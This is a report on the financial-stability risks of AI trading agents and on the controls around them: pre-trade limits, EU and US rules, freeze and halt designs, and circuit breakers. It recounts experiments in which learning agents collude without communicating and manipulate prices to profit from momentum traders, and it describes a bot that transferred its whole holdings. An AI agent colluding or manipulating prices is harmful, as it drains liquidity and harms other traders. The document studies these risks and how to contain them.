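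*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes other simulated markets with a wider range of traders. Lopez-Lira (2025) built an open-source framework in which LLM agents trade against value investors, momentum traders, market makers and contrarians. Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a varied group of LLM investors produced price movements similar to those in real markets. This result is encouraging, but a simulation that looks realistic on ordinary days may still model a crash inaccurately.

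### Learning agents that start a run

Agents can also rush to sell without any false news. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a bulletin published by the European Central Bank (ECB), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compare LLM agents with agents that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another.

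The simulation models a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom must choose whether to withdraw their money now or wait. Withdrawing pays 1. Waiting may pay up to 2, but each withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay. Everyone should withdraw if the fund is weak and stay if it is strong. If the fund is somewhere in between, an investor should stay only if enough others do.

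When the fund could default and pay nothing, the Q-learning agents all withdrew, even from strong funds. Each agent learns by moving its estimate of an action's payoff a tenth of the way towards each new result. If a fund has an 80 percent chance of success and everyone else is withdrawing, waiting still pays about 1.05 on average, slightly more than withdrawing. But a single default lowers an estimate of 1.05 to about 0.94, and the agent switches to withdrawing. It then rarely waits, so it has few chances to discover that the default was bad luck. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect.

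The LLM agents, which all used DeepSeek's R1 model, did not have this problem. They worked out the average payoff from the description and stayed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, some withdrew and others stayed despite having identical instructions, because they had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The agents acted more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, which gave them a basis for guessing what others would do.

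This seems to contradict Wang and Saxena, whose LLM agents acted together without any private information. The results probably differ because an alarming headline gives every agent the same reason to sell, while the fund's middle range gives no clear reason either way. LLM agents may be most likely to herd when one piece of news points strongly in one direction.

The bulletin suggests that circuit breakers might be needed to curb excessive withdrawals. Its simulation did not test one and has no market price that could trigger a price-based halt. The result comes from one LLM and a basic form of Q-learning, so more advanced trading software might avoid the hot stove effect.

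### Agents that learn to collude

Learning agents can also coordinate in ways that benefit them at other traders' expense. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes experiments with Dou and Ji in which Q-learning agents receive private information about an asset and learn how aggressively to trade on it. The agents never communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they often trade less than competitors normally would.

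Suppose two agents know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 10,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $4. For simplicity, they both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $108 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | $104 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | $106 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

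Both agents earn more if they both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more while the other doesn't. In the experiments, the agents sometimes learned to prevent this by trading aggressively for a while whenever the price moved past a certain level, which made the extra buying unprofitable. They learned to do so when there was little random trading, probably because it was then easier to infer from the price that an agent had bought more.

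The agents also colluded when random trading was heavy, but for a different reason. After a few bad results, they stopped trying aggressive trades, which raised their profits. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At medium levels of random trading, the agents did not collude. The ECB study's agents showed the same weakness in learning when they stopped trusting the fund, but in that simulation it caused a harmful run.

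Collusion leaves other traders with less liquidity and less informative prices. In the example, the price stops at $104 instead of $108 when the share is worth $110. More advanced agents that could plan ahead also learned to manipulate prices. After good news, they pushed the price above the share's true value and then sold to momentum traders. This made prices more volatile and fragile.

Goldstein argues that such experiments apply well to real markets because AI agents, unlike people, do not know that they are in an experiment. That answers one common objection, but agents can still behave differently in a real market because the market itself is different. Q-learning agents may need very many rounds to settle on a strategy, and real competitors would change their own strategies in that time. His account therefore shows that collusion can arise without communication, but not that it is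 happening on exchanges. Researchers cannot easily check whether it is, because market data do not show which traders use which algorithms.

Most LLM agents do not learn by trial and error in this way, but they may still be able to collude. Anand and colleagues cite experiments by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which LLM agents set prices for goods and learned to keep those prices high. The agents competed repeatedly, so they could respond to one another's earlier prices. Setting a product's price is also simpler than trading in a market with many anonymous participants.

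Collusion and herding need different remedies. Colluding agents profit by trading less over many rounds, whereas herding agents often lose their owners' money by selling at the same time. Different clocks or a fast path can slow herding, but agents that quietly trade too little would not trigger a halt designed for sharp falls. Regulators usually look for messages or other proof of an agreement between traders, and Goldstein thinks they may need another approach for software that can collude without one. Even if collusion never causes a crash, it could leave the market with less liquidity when one begins.

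## Limits and automatic stops around the agent

Every agent in Wang and Saxena's simulated market had a fast path and hard limits, and this combination held up in all 15 variations. Regulators in the US and Europe already require many similar controls, but they wrote their rules for brokers and trading firms, not for customers who connect an LLM agent to a brokerage account.

### What US brokers must check

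Knight Capital paid its $12 million penalty for violating Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC introduced after the 2010 crash. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's system to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. The system must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

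An order from a customer's agent needs the same checks as any other order. If an agent with $2,000 in its account tries to buy $1 million of shares, the broker cannot rely on the agent to notice that the order is too large. But the rule places no duty on the customer, who can connect an agent without testing it or giving it a kill switch.

The credit limits mainly protect the broker from trades it might have to pay for. If an agent puts its owner's $30,000 in cash into a share that then falls by half, the owner loses $15,000 without the agent exceeding any credit limit. The rule lets the broker set each limit. It covers only securities, so it does not apply to an agent buying bitcoin.

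### Europe's rules for algorithmic trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), usually called RTS 6, binds investment firms that trade by algorithm and firms that offer direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to a trading venue under the firm's trading code. Its requirements cover the whole life of an algorithm. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

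| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before an algorithm goes live | Test it away from the live market, get approval from a person chosen by senior management, and limit its orders, positions and venues |
| Before each order | Block orders outside a price range or above a maximum value or size, and limit the number of messages sent |
| During trading | Have both the trader and independent risk staff monitor the algorithm, with alerts within five seconds |
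| In an emergency | Cancel any or all orders that have not yet traded |
| Once a year | Test the systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat itself. Once the algorithm reaches that limit, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. A limit like this could have stopped Knight's router much sooner. Firms must also adjust their risk limits as liquidity changes.

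Kill functionality is the RTS 6 term for the emergency power to cancel orders. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, expects a single decision to be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset. Cancelling orders does not sell anything the firm already holds, so the firm needs a separate plan for its remaining positions. It must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

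ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats an order as algorithmic trading if software chose its price, quantity or timing, even when a trader authorized it. A firm therefore cannot avoid RTS 6 by having a person approve each order an LLM agent proposes. The briefing is non-binding guidance for national supervisors, but it shows how they are likely to read the law.

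Under ESMA's briefing, traders should not be able to override a hard block or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order details. That would make it harder to dismiss hundreds of warnings at once, as the Citigroup trader did.

RTS 6 and the EU law behind it do not mention AI, but they cover an LLM agent because it is an algorithm. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a model or replacing an outside supplier. Firms using LLM agents could face this decision often, because a supplier may update its model while the firm's own code stays the same. The firm must also be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

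Retail customers are not investment firms, so RTS 6 does not bind them directly. If a client with direct electronic access is not an investment firm, ESMA holds the access provider solely responsible for the client's compliance. But placing orders through a broker's app may not count as direct access. ESMA also says that a firm executing orders from another market participant's algorithm is trading by algorithm. That reasoning could make a broker responsible for orders from a customer's agent, but ESMA's example involves two firms and the briefing does not discuss retail agents.

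### What supervisors have found

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed and tested the software. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for each control, and some compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked. Some firms tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms relied on the seller's tests. The FCA required formal assurances from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

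This is good evidence that specialist firms can build working limits, although the FCA relied heavily on the firms' own assessments. Little of it applies to retail brokers or their customers' agents. ESMA's wider review in 2024 found that most EU firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust.

FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, added a chapter on generative AI to its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025). The chapter, *GenAI*, suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict what agents do and where a person should oversee them. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a follow-up post from January 2026, lists "trade execution agents" among the types that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore.

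Neither document creates a new requirement. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes that existing rules still apply when member firms use AI. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". But an agent that a customer brings to a broker is not the broker's use of AI, and FINRA's remarks do not explain how much of the agent's behavior the broker must supervise.

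For now, brokers' terms generally leave the losses with the customer. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* compared several US platforms and found that all of their terms put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The US scheme that protects customers when a broker fails does not cover an agent's bad trades. Platforms' controls on agents differ more than their terms do. Coinbase, for example, lets customers cap an agent's capital and trade size and restrict which assets it can use.

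### Checks before an order leaves

Finder also describes how, in February 2026, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip but sent its entire holdings, which the bot said were worth about a quarter of a million dollars. Its builder had told it to "make no mistakes", but that instruction could not block the transfer. A $100 limit on tips, enforced by separate code, could have prevented the loss.

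A customer or broker could place similar code between an agent and the market. The code should hold the only login to the brokerage account, so the agent cannot bypass it. It should also run somewhere the agent cannot edit files, because some LLM agents can write and run their own programs. The settings below are invented for a smaller company's share that trades near $100 with a normal spread of four cents.

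| Control | Setting | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the price | No more than 2 seconds | Reject the order if the price is older |
| Second price source | Within 0.5 percent of the first | Reject the order if they disagree |
| Depth | Order no larger than a tenth of the shares bid for or offered within 0.5 percent of the price | Reduce the order |
| Size | At most 100 shares per order, 100 shares traded every ten minutes and 400 shares held | Reject anything larger |
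| Fast path | Price moves 2 percent in a minute, spread exceeds 20 cents, feed stops for 10 seconds or venue issues a notice | Freeze the agent and cancel its resting orders |
| Loss limit | $900 | Halt the agent until a named person restarts it |

The data checks come first because the later checks depend on them. A missing price should count as a failed check, and the second price source must be independent of the first. News needs its own check because a headline can be false even when prices are accurate.

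The depth check then limits the order to a tenth of the visible bids close to the current price. If those bids total 2,000 shares, the agent could sell up to 200, so the 100-share cap applies first. If they fall to 200 shares, the agent can sell only 20. Limiting the order to a tenth leaves some protection against bids that disappear or were never genuine.

Every order that passes should be a limit order. For example, if the best bid is $99.98, the code could block the agent from selling below $99.50. The cap on shares traded every ten minutes stops the agent from getting around the 100-share cap by quickly placing many small orders.

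### Freezing, halting and restarting

The fast path monitors the market even when the agent is not sending orders. Code can easily read a price, a spread or a venue's status signal, but it has more trouble with a notice in ordinary language, such as one announcing a change in collateral rules. The language model can read such notices and request a freeze, but it should not be able to lift one. A fake notice that fooled the model could then stop trading needlessly but could not restart it in a dangerous market.

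A freeze should also cancel resting orders. The code must wait for the broker to confirm each cancellation because an order may trade while the request is on its way. Until the broker confirms, the code should assume the order might have traded.

A short freeze can end automatically after ten minutes of normal prices and spreads. Reaching the loss limit is more serious, so only a named person, or a deputy when that person is away, should be able to restart the agent. In this design, before a restart, the two price sources must agree and the spread must stay below eight cents for 15 minutes. The agent's record of its shares and orders must also match the broker's. The person then writes down what caused the halt and decides whether the agent should continue.

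Restarting should not reset the loss limit. If the limit is $900 and the agent has lost $600 when it restarts, it should halt again after losing another $300. Resetting the limit would allow a total loss of $1,500, and another restart could allow even more. If many agents use this design, they should restart at different times and place small orders at first, to avoid another rush of orders.

The owner can test these controls by replaying past crashes through them. The FCA found that some firms deliberately test their algorithms on periods of market stress and quickly add new periods to those tests. Unlike a language model, the fast path cannot have learned about a famous crash from training data, so a replay tests it fairly as long as nobody has adjusted the thresholds to fit that crash.

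Recorded prices do not respond to the agent's orders, so a replay can understate the damage from selling. A replay also covers only past failures, so the owner should add invented ones, such as a negative price, a cancelled trade or a feed that keeps repeating an old price, and measure how long the code takes to cancel every order. The yearly RTS 6 test checks whether systems can handle double the normal peak volume, but a system can pass it and still make bad trades.

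### One account in a price gap

Suppose an LLM agent has bought 300 shares at $100 with its owner's cash and has a resting order to buy 100 more at $98. Its loss limit is 3 percent of $30,000, or $900. The agent reaches that limit when the best bid falls to $97. The model takes four minutes to decide. At 10:02, heavy selling makes the price drop across a gap in the order book. The fall is too small to trigger an exchange pause because smaller companies' shares can have wider price limits.

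| Time | Best bid | Best offer | Agent without controls | Agent with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $99.98 | $100.02 | Holds 300 shares, with an order to buy 100 at $98 | The same |
| 10:01 | $99.40 | $99.90 | Leaves the order in the book | Freezes because of the wide spread and cancels the order |
| 10:02 | $94.00 | $96.00 | Buys 100 shares at $98 as the price falls, then starts a new decision | Halts with 300 shares and a loss of $1,800 |
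| 10:03 | $93.80 | $95.80 | Model is still deciding | Remains halted |
| 10:04 | $93.50 | $95.70 | Model is still deciding | Remains halted |
| 10:05 | $93.20 | $95.60 | Model is still deciding | Remains halted |
| 10:06 | $93.00 | $95.50 | Sells 400 shares at an average of $90 | Remains halted |
| 10:15 | $97.90 | $97.94 | Has no shares and a loss of $3,800 | Spread is normal, so the 15-minute wait begins |
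| 10:30 | $98.00 | $98.04 | Has no shares and a loss of $3,800 | Named person can restart the agent, with a loss of $600 |

The agent without controls paid $39,800 for its 400 shares. At 10:06, it sold them in lots of 100 at $93, $91, $89 and $87 for a total of $36,000, a loss of $3,800. Its resting order accounts for $1,100 of that loss, because without the shares bought through that order, the agent would not have had to sell the last 100 at $87.

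The agent with controls still far exceeded its $900 limit. No code can sell at $97 if the bids jump from $99.40 to $94. If the bids at 10:02 were for 100 shares each at $94, $92 and $90, a stop-loss at $97 would still have lost $2,400.

The controls led to a better result here because the price recovered. If the company had been in real trouble and the best bid had dropped to $85 by 10:30, the halted agent would have been down $4,500, or $700 more than the agent that sold. Halting gives the better result only if the price ends above $87.33. The controls prevented a late sale into a thin book, but they could not detect whether the fall was temporary.

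Only a smaller position reliably limits the damage from a gap. If the owner wants to lose no more than $900 in a sudden 10 percent fall, the agent can hold at most 90 shares, because each $100 share would lose $10. An owner who gives it 300 shares should expect to lose about $3,000 in such a gap, whatever the loss limit is.

### When stopping the agent causes harm

Freezing an agent is riskier if its owner has borrowed money. Suppose the owner borrowed $20,000 of the $30,000 and the lender requires the owner's stake to stay above 25 percent of the shares' value. The lender will sell the shares once the price falls to $88.89, even if the agent is frozen. The safest remedy is to keep cash in reserve and let the code use it to repay part of the loan. Repaying $3,000 would lower the liquidation price to $75.56. The repayment must not depend on the language model, and it works only if the broker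 can credit the money in time.

Freezing can also interrupt a hedge. Suppose an agent buys $30,000 of shares and plans to short the same amount of an index fund, but the freeze begins after it has shorted only $10,000. If both fall by 6 percent, it loses $1,800 on the shares and gains $600 on the short. The completed hedge would have lost nothing. The code could treat the two positions as one and allow only orders that bring them closer to balance, but it would then need accurate prices for both when prices are least reliable. For a small account, it may be simpler to buy the shares and open the short in small matching steps, so that little is unhedged at any time.

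A market maker that stops trading takes liquidity away from everyone else, as happened in 2010. It could instead widen its spread and cut its quotes from 1,000 shares to 100 before withdrawing completely. This keeps some liquidity in the market, but the firm may lose money on every share it buys during a real crash. It cannot reasonably keep buying until it fails, so gradual withdrawal reduces the loss of liquidity but does not prevent it.

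False halts become more frequent as an owner adds triggers. If each of five triggers gives a false alarm in one minute out of every 1,000, an agent will freeze needlessly about twice in a 390-minute trading day. Requiring two triggers to fire before a freeze would prevent many false halts, but it could delay a necessary one. As a compromise, the first trigger to fire could block purchases and reduce order sizes, and the second could freeze the agent completely.

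The thresholds should also suit each share, since a 20-cent spread may be normal for one company's shares and alarming for another's. Owners will be tempted to loosen a trigger after several false alarms, so any looser setting should expire automatically rather than stay in place for two years, as Citigroup's did.

### When a person should approve a trade

Human approval is a limited safeguard because people respond slowly to urgent requests and carelessly to frequent ones. Suppose an agent proposes 40 trades a day and one in 400 is badly wrong. The owner will see a bad trade about once every ten trading days, after approving hundreds of good ones. Checking each request for a minute would take 40 minutes a day, so many owners would soon press "approve" automatically.

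It makes more sense to require approval only for unusual decisions that can wait, such as buying a new type of asset, borrowing money or restarting after a halt. Cancelling orders and freezing the agent should never need approval, because a delay could be expensive.

An approval should also expire. If the owner approves a sale 20 minutes after the agent proposed it and the price has moved by more than 0.5 percent in that time, the code should reject the order and request a new one. This prevents a sale at a price the owner never saw, but the agent may fail to sell during a fast fall.

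An agent cannot raise its own hard limit, but an anxious owner might raise it to win back a loss. To guard against this, a broker could apply lower limits immediately and higher ones only after 24 hours. Retail customers usually lack the independent risk staff who can question such an increase at a trading firm, so the delay is a weaker substitute.

### Reduce-only mode

Reduce-only mode is a compromise between trading normally and freezing. The agent can shrink its positions but cannot add to them or open new ones. An agent that holds 300 shares can sell up to 300, while one that has shorted 300 can buy up to 300. The code also has to count resting orders, or an agent holding 300 shares could place two orders to sell 300 each and end up short if both fill.

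This mode is most useful when borrowed money makes a complete freeze dangerous. In the earlier loan example, selling 100 shares at $94 and using the money to repay the loan would lower the liquidation price from $88.89 to $70.67. The agent would keep 200 shares and be much less likely to face a forced sale at a worse price. An agent that has not borrowed does not face this kind of forced sale, so it usually has less reason to sell in a thin market.

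Reduce-only mode can make a crash worse if many agents holding the same stock enter it at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 300 shares. After a bad headline, 600 want to sell everything and 400 want to buy another 100 each. Normally, they would sell 180,000 shares and buy 40,000, for net selling of 140,000. Reduce-only mode blocks the purchases but allows the sales, so net selling rises to 180,000.

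Checking depth separately for each account does not prevent this. If buyers want 5,000 shares near the current price, each agent can sell up to 500 under the one-tenth rule, so every 300-share sale passes. Together, the agents are trying to sell 36 times as many shares as buyers want. Limiting each agent to selling a tenth of its position every ten minutes would cut the first wave to 18,000 shares, still more than three times what buyers want.

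Agents without loans should therefore stop trading completely, while those with loans should sell only enough to move away from liquidation. A broker could also set a shared selling limit for all its customers' agents, based on the available bids. If there were bids for 5,000 shares, for example, the agents could sell 500 in total before waiting for the order book to refill. The broker would have to choose whose orders go first, and a borrower might face liquidation while waiting. The limit also would not slow agents at other brokers, which could use up the bids first.

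## Trading halts across a whole market

Exchanges can halt trading for every broker's customers at once. US exchanges have two systems for this, one for the whole stock market and one for individual stocks. Both apply equally whether a person, a simple program or a language model sent the order.

### Halts at 7, 13 and 20 percent

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 22.6 percent in a day. They tightened the rules after the 2010 crash, which had not reached the 10 percent threshold then in force. The current rules, which began in 2013, are based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The table shows how they apply if that close was 5,000.

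| Fall since the previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 percent | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 percent | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. If the index reaches 4,650 at 10 a.m., trading in all US shares stops until 10:15. If the index then recovers to 4,800 and drops to 4,600, trading continues, and the next halt comes at 4,350. Share options and share-index futures also stop trading during a halt, so traders cannot sell those instead.

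The previous close doesn't change during the day, so a slow fall counts as much as a sudden one. But a share that makes up 1 percent of the index could lose half its value and lower the index by only 0.5 percent.

### A price band that follows the share down

The system for single shares is called Limit Up-Limit Down. It sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes' trades, and no trade can take place outside it. For most of the day, the band is 5 percent either side of the average for a large company's shares and 10 percent for those of most smaller companies.

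Suppose a large company's share has averaged $100, so the lower edge of the band is $95. A burst of selling uses up the higher bids, and the best offer drops to $95. If it stays there for 15 seconds, the share's listing exchange pauses trading in the share on every US venue for five minutes, then reopens trading with an auction.

The band works less well when the price falls steadily, because the average falls too. In this example, the share drops by $1 a minute and trades at an even pace.

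| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Five-minute average | Lower edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $98.00 | $99.60 | $94.62 |
| 5 | $95.00 | $97.50 | $92.63 |
| 10 | $90.00 | $92.50 | $87.88 |
| 15 | $85.00 | $87.50 | $83.13 |

The share in the table loses 15 percent in 15 minutes without triggering a pause. Once it has been falling for five minutes, the average equals the price two and a half minutes earlier, so the price reaches the edge only if it drops about 5 percent in that time, or roughly 2 percent a minute. The real system updates the average only when it has moved by at least 1 percent. That delay lowers the required speed to about 1.7 percent a minute at some moments, but the share would still not pause.

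This is why the exchange in Wang and Saxena's simulation never paused trading after the false headline. A narrower band would catch slower falls, but it would also pause trading more often on ordinary news. Xetra, the main German share-trading system, uses a second band around the last auction price. That price does not change between auctions, so a long decline eventually reaches the edge of the band.

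### How a halt can attract buyers or hurry sellers

The best-known argument for halts, from Greenwald and Stein's *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991), concerns the investors who could end a crash by buying.

Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $95 and the last trade was at $90. In a fast market, the price can move before a market order arrives, so the order might fill at $84 or at $100. If both are equally likely, the average price is $92 and buying still looks worthwhile, but the investor has an even chance of overpaying by $5. Greenwald and Stein call this transactional risk. A cautious investor will buy less or wait, which reduces buying when the market is already short of buyers.

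A halt gives investors who think a share is cheap time to place orders. The exchange can collect these orders and show the price at which buying and selling would balance, so the investors know roughly what they will pay. A limit order would also prevent overpaying, but it might fill just as worse news arrives. The argument depends on such investors existing and having money to buy. If the company has lost its value, a halt only delays the fall.

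Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) looks at how traders who have to sell behave when a halt might leave them stuck. Suppose a fund can sell its shares gradually, losing $20,000 to slippage, or all at once, losing $50,000. If a halt interrupts the gradual sale, the fund expects to lose another $150,000. Selling at once is cheaper on average when the chance of a halt is above 20 percent. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and can lead the next fund to sell at once too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

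In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Xing found a magnet effect even when nobody has to sell by a deadline. In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares. They can carry a large loan while the market is open because they can sell a little whenever the price drops. As a halt approaches, they have to sell shares to cut the loan to an amount they can safely carry while trading is closed. The buyers are pessimists, who will only buy at a low price. The price therefore falls further and swings more, and the market is more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the rule.

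The halt in that model lasts for the rest of the day, so it resembles the US halt at a 20 percent decline more than the 15-minute halts. A short halt delays sellers less, so it should give them less reason to hurry. The distance to the next threshold also matters, because a trader who expects the market to reopen briefly and then close for the day has little time to sell.

Nobody knows whether LLM agents would produce a magnet effect. The thresholds are public, so a model may well have seen them in training, and an agent could reason that it should sell before trading halts. Wang and Saxena's simulation could not show whether they would, because its agents traded at rates measured in tests that did not mention a halt.

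The length of a halt also affects LLM agents differently from faster software. An agent that takes 240 seconds to decide can make one decision during a five-minute pause and three during a 15-minute halt. It could use that time to check a doubtful headline. But if thousands of agents read the same news during the halt, they may all send sell orders for the reopening auction. The auction would at least match those orders with all the waiting buyers at once, rather than letting each sale lower the price for the next.

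### US funds and shares on 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after heavy selling in China. The SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* reports 1,278 Limit Up-Limit Down pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a share, had most of the trouble. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund was down 26 percent at one point, although the index it tracks was down only a little over 5 percent at its lowest.

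Market makers usually prevent such gaps by buying the cheap fund and selling the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or were paused, so market makers could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a further fall. A pause meant to steady one share could therefore drive buyers away from a fund that held it. Some funds were paused again as they recovered, because a rapid rise also reaches the edge of the band.

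The index never fell 7 percent, so the market-wide halt did not start. In the first few minutes, the index understated the losses because it still used Friday's closing price for shares that had not opened. Exchanges later changed how a paused share reopens. The listing exchange now extends the pause if the auction would set a price too far from the earlier one, and other venues must wait for that auction.

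The pauses happened in the funds that were already falling fastest, so in a comparison with funds that kept trading, the paused funds would look worse even if the pauses had helped.

Hautsch and Horvath tried to deal with this problem in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). Using Nasdaq order-book data and a difference-in-differences design, they compared changes around a pause with changes in similar episodes without one. The match between episodes is never perfect, but this is better evidence than an account of a single chaotic morning. They found that pauses tended to break the price trend and helped traders work out a new price. However, price swings and spreads grew afterwards, so the pauses did not calm the market. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

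### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

The index fell 5 percent on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, which halted trading for 15 minutes. About six minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7 percent. On 7 January, the index fell 5 percent less than 15 minutes after the opening, and was down 7 percent within about two minutes of trading restarting. China's securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

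This is consistent with the magnet effect. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, whereas the first two US thresholds are six points apart. Something similar happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when point losses in the Dow triggered halts. Trading paused after the Dow fell 350 points, and 24 minutes after trading resumed, the Dow had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market early.

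But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The regulator announced new limits on those sales the same day it suspended the halt, so a calmer market the next morning could have come from either decision. Chinese shares kept falling that month without the halt. The CSI 300 closed about 5 percent down on 11 January and about 6 percent down on 26 January. Neither closing loss reached 7 percent, which mildly supports the magnet explanation, but two days are too few to be conclusive.

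### The US halts of March 2020

The current US market-wide circuit breakers first halted trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. They did so on four days that month, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7 percent.

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0 percent |
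| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2 percent |

The index never fell by 13 percent, and on 18 March it finished above the level at which trading had stopped. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts. It concluded that they had worked as intended, found no sign of a magnet effect and recommended keeping the thresholds. Some of its members run the halts, so they were partly judging their own system.

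The four days also offered few chances to see a magnet effect. On 16 March, the index was past the threshold about a second after the opening, so traders had no time to speed up their selling during the session. On 9 and 12 March, it reached the threshold in about five minutes. The index approached the threshold over several hours only on 18 March.

Big news preceded each of the early halts. An oil price war broke out before the 9 March halt, the US announced a ban on most travel from Europe the evening before the 12 March halt, and the Federal Reserve made an emergency interest-rate cut the day before the 16 March halt. Nobody can know whether prices would have fallen further without the halts. The US halts show that a market can reopen after 15 minutes without collapsing, and the Chinese halts are a good reason not to set two thresholds close together. All of this evidence comes from trading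 by people and conventional software.

### The Bank of England's question about AI trading

None of these halts is specific to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of an AI-specific halt in *Agents of change*, a speech given in Sintra, Portugal, on 29 June. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could then make a market under stress more volatile.

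Breeden listed questions that simulations could help answer, including whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents' goals could take account of public policy, and whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a halt or say what threshold would trigger one, how long it would last or who would order it. Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, is accurate only if "explores" means that the Bank is doing research.

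The research had begun before the speech. In April, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could worsen a selloff, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank had taken a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank, which is Germany's central bank, and with the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They want to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

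Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes Project Logos, which appears to be part of the same work. The project, run with the BIS Innovation Hub, puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in simulated markets. Its results could be more useful for policy than another estimate of how many agents cause a crash. If varying when agents decide reduces herding much more than varying their models, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation, regulators might prefer a timing rule to a halt. Researchers can also simulate the same crash with and without a halt, which is impossible in real markets, though the result will depend on how realistically the simulated buyers behave.

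### What Hall and the Financial Policy Committee added

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called *Principals and Agents*, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* (2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. This is compatible with his 2025 statement, because he was then describing conditions at the time and in 2026 he was describing a possible future.

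Hall had already suggested a remedy in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. According to Global Trading's piece of the same title, he wanted every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits and a person outside it with a kill switch, and he would hold the trading manager responsible for any harm. These controls would apply to individual firms, not to the whole market. Hall said the views were his own.

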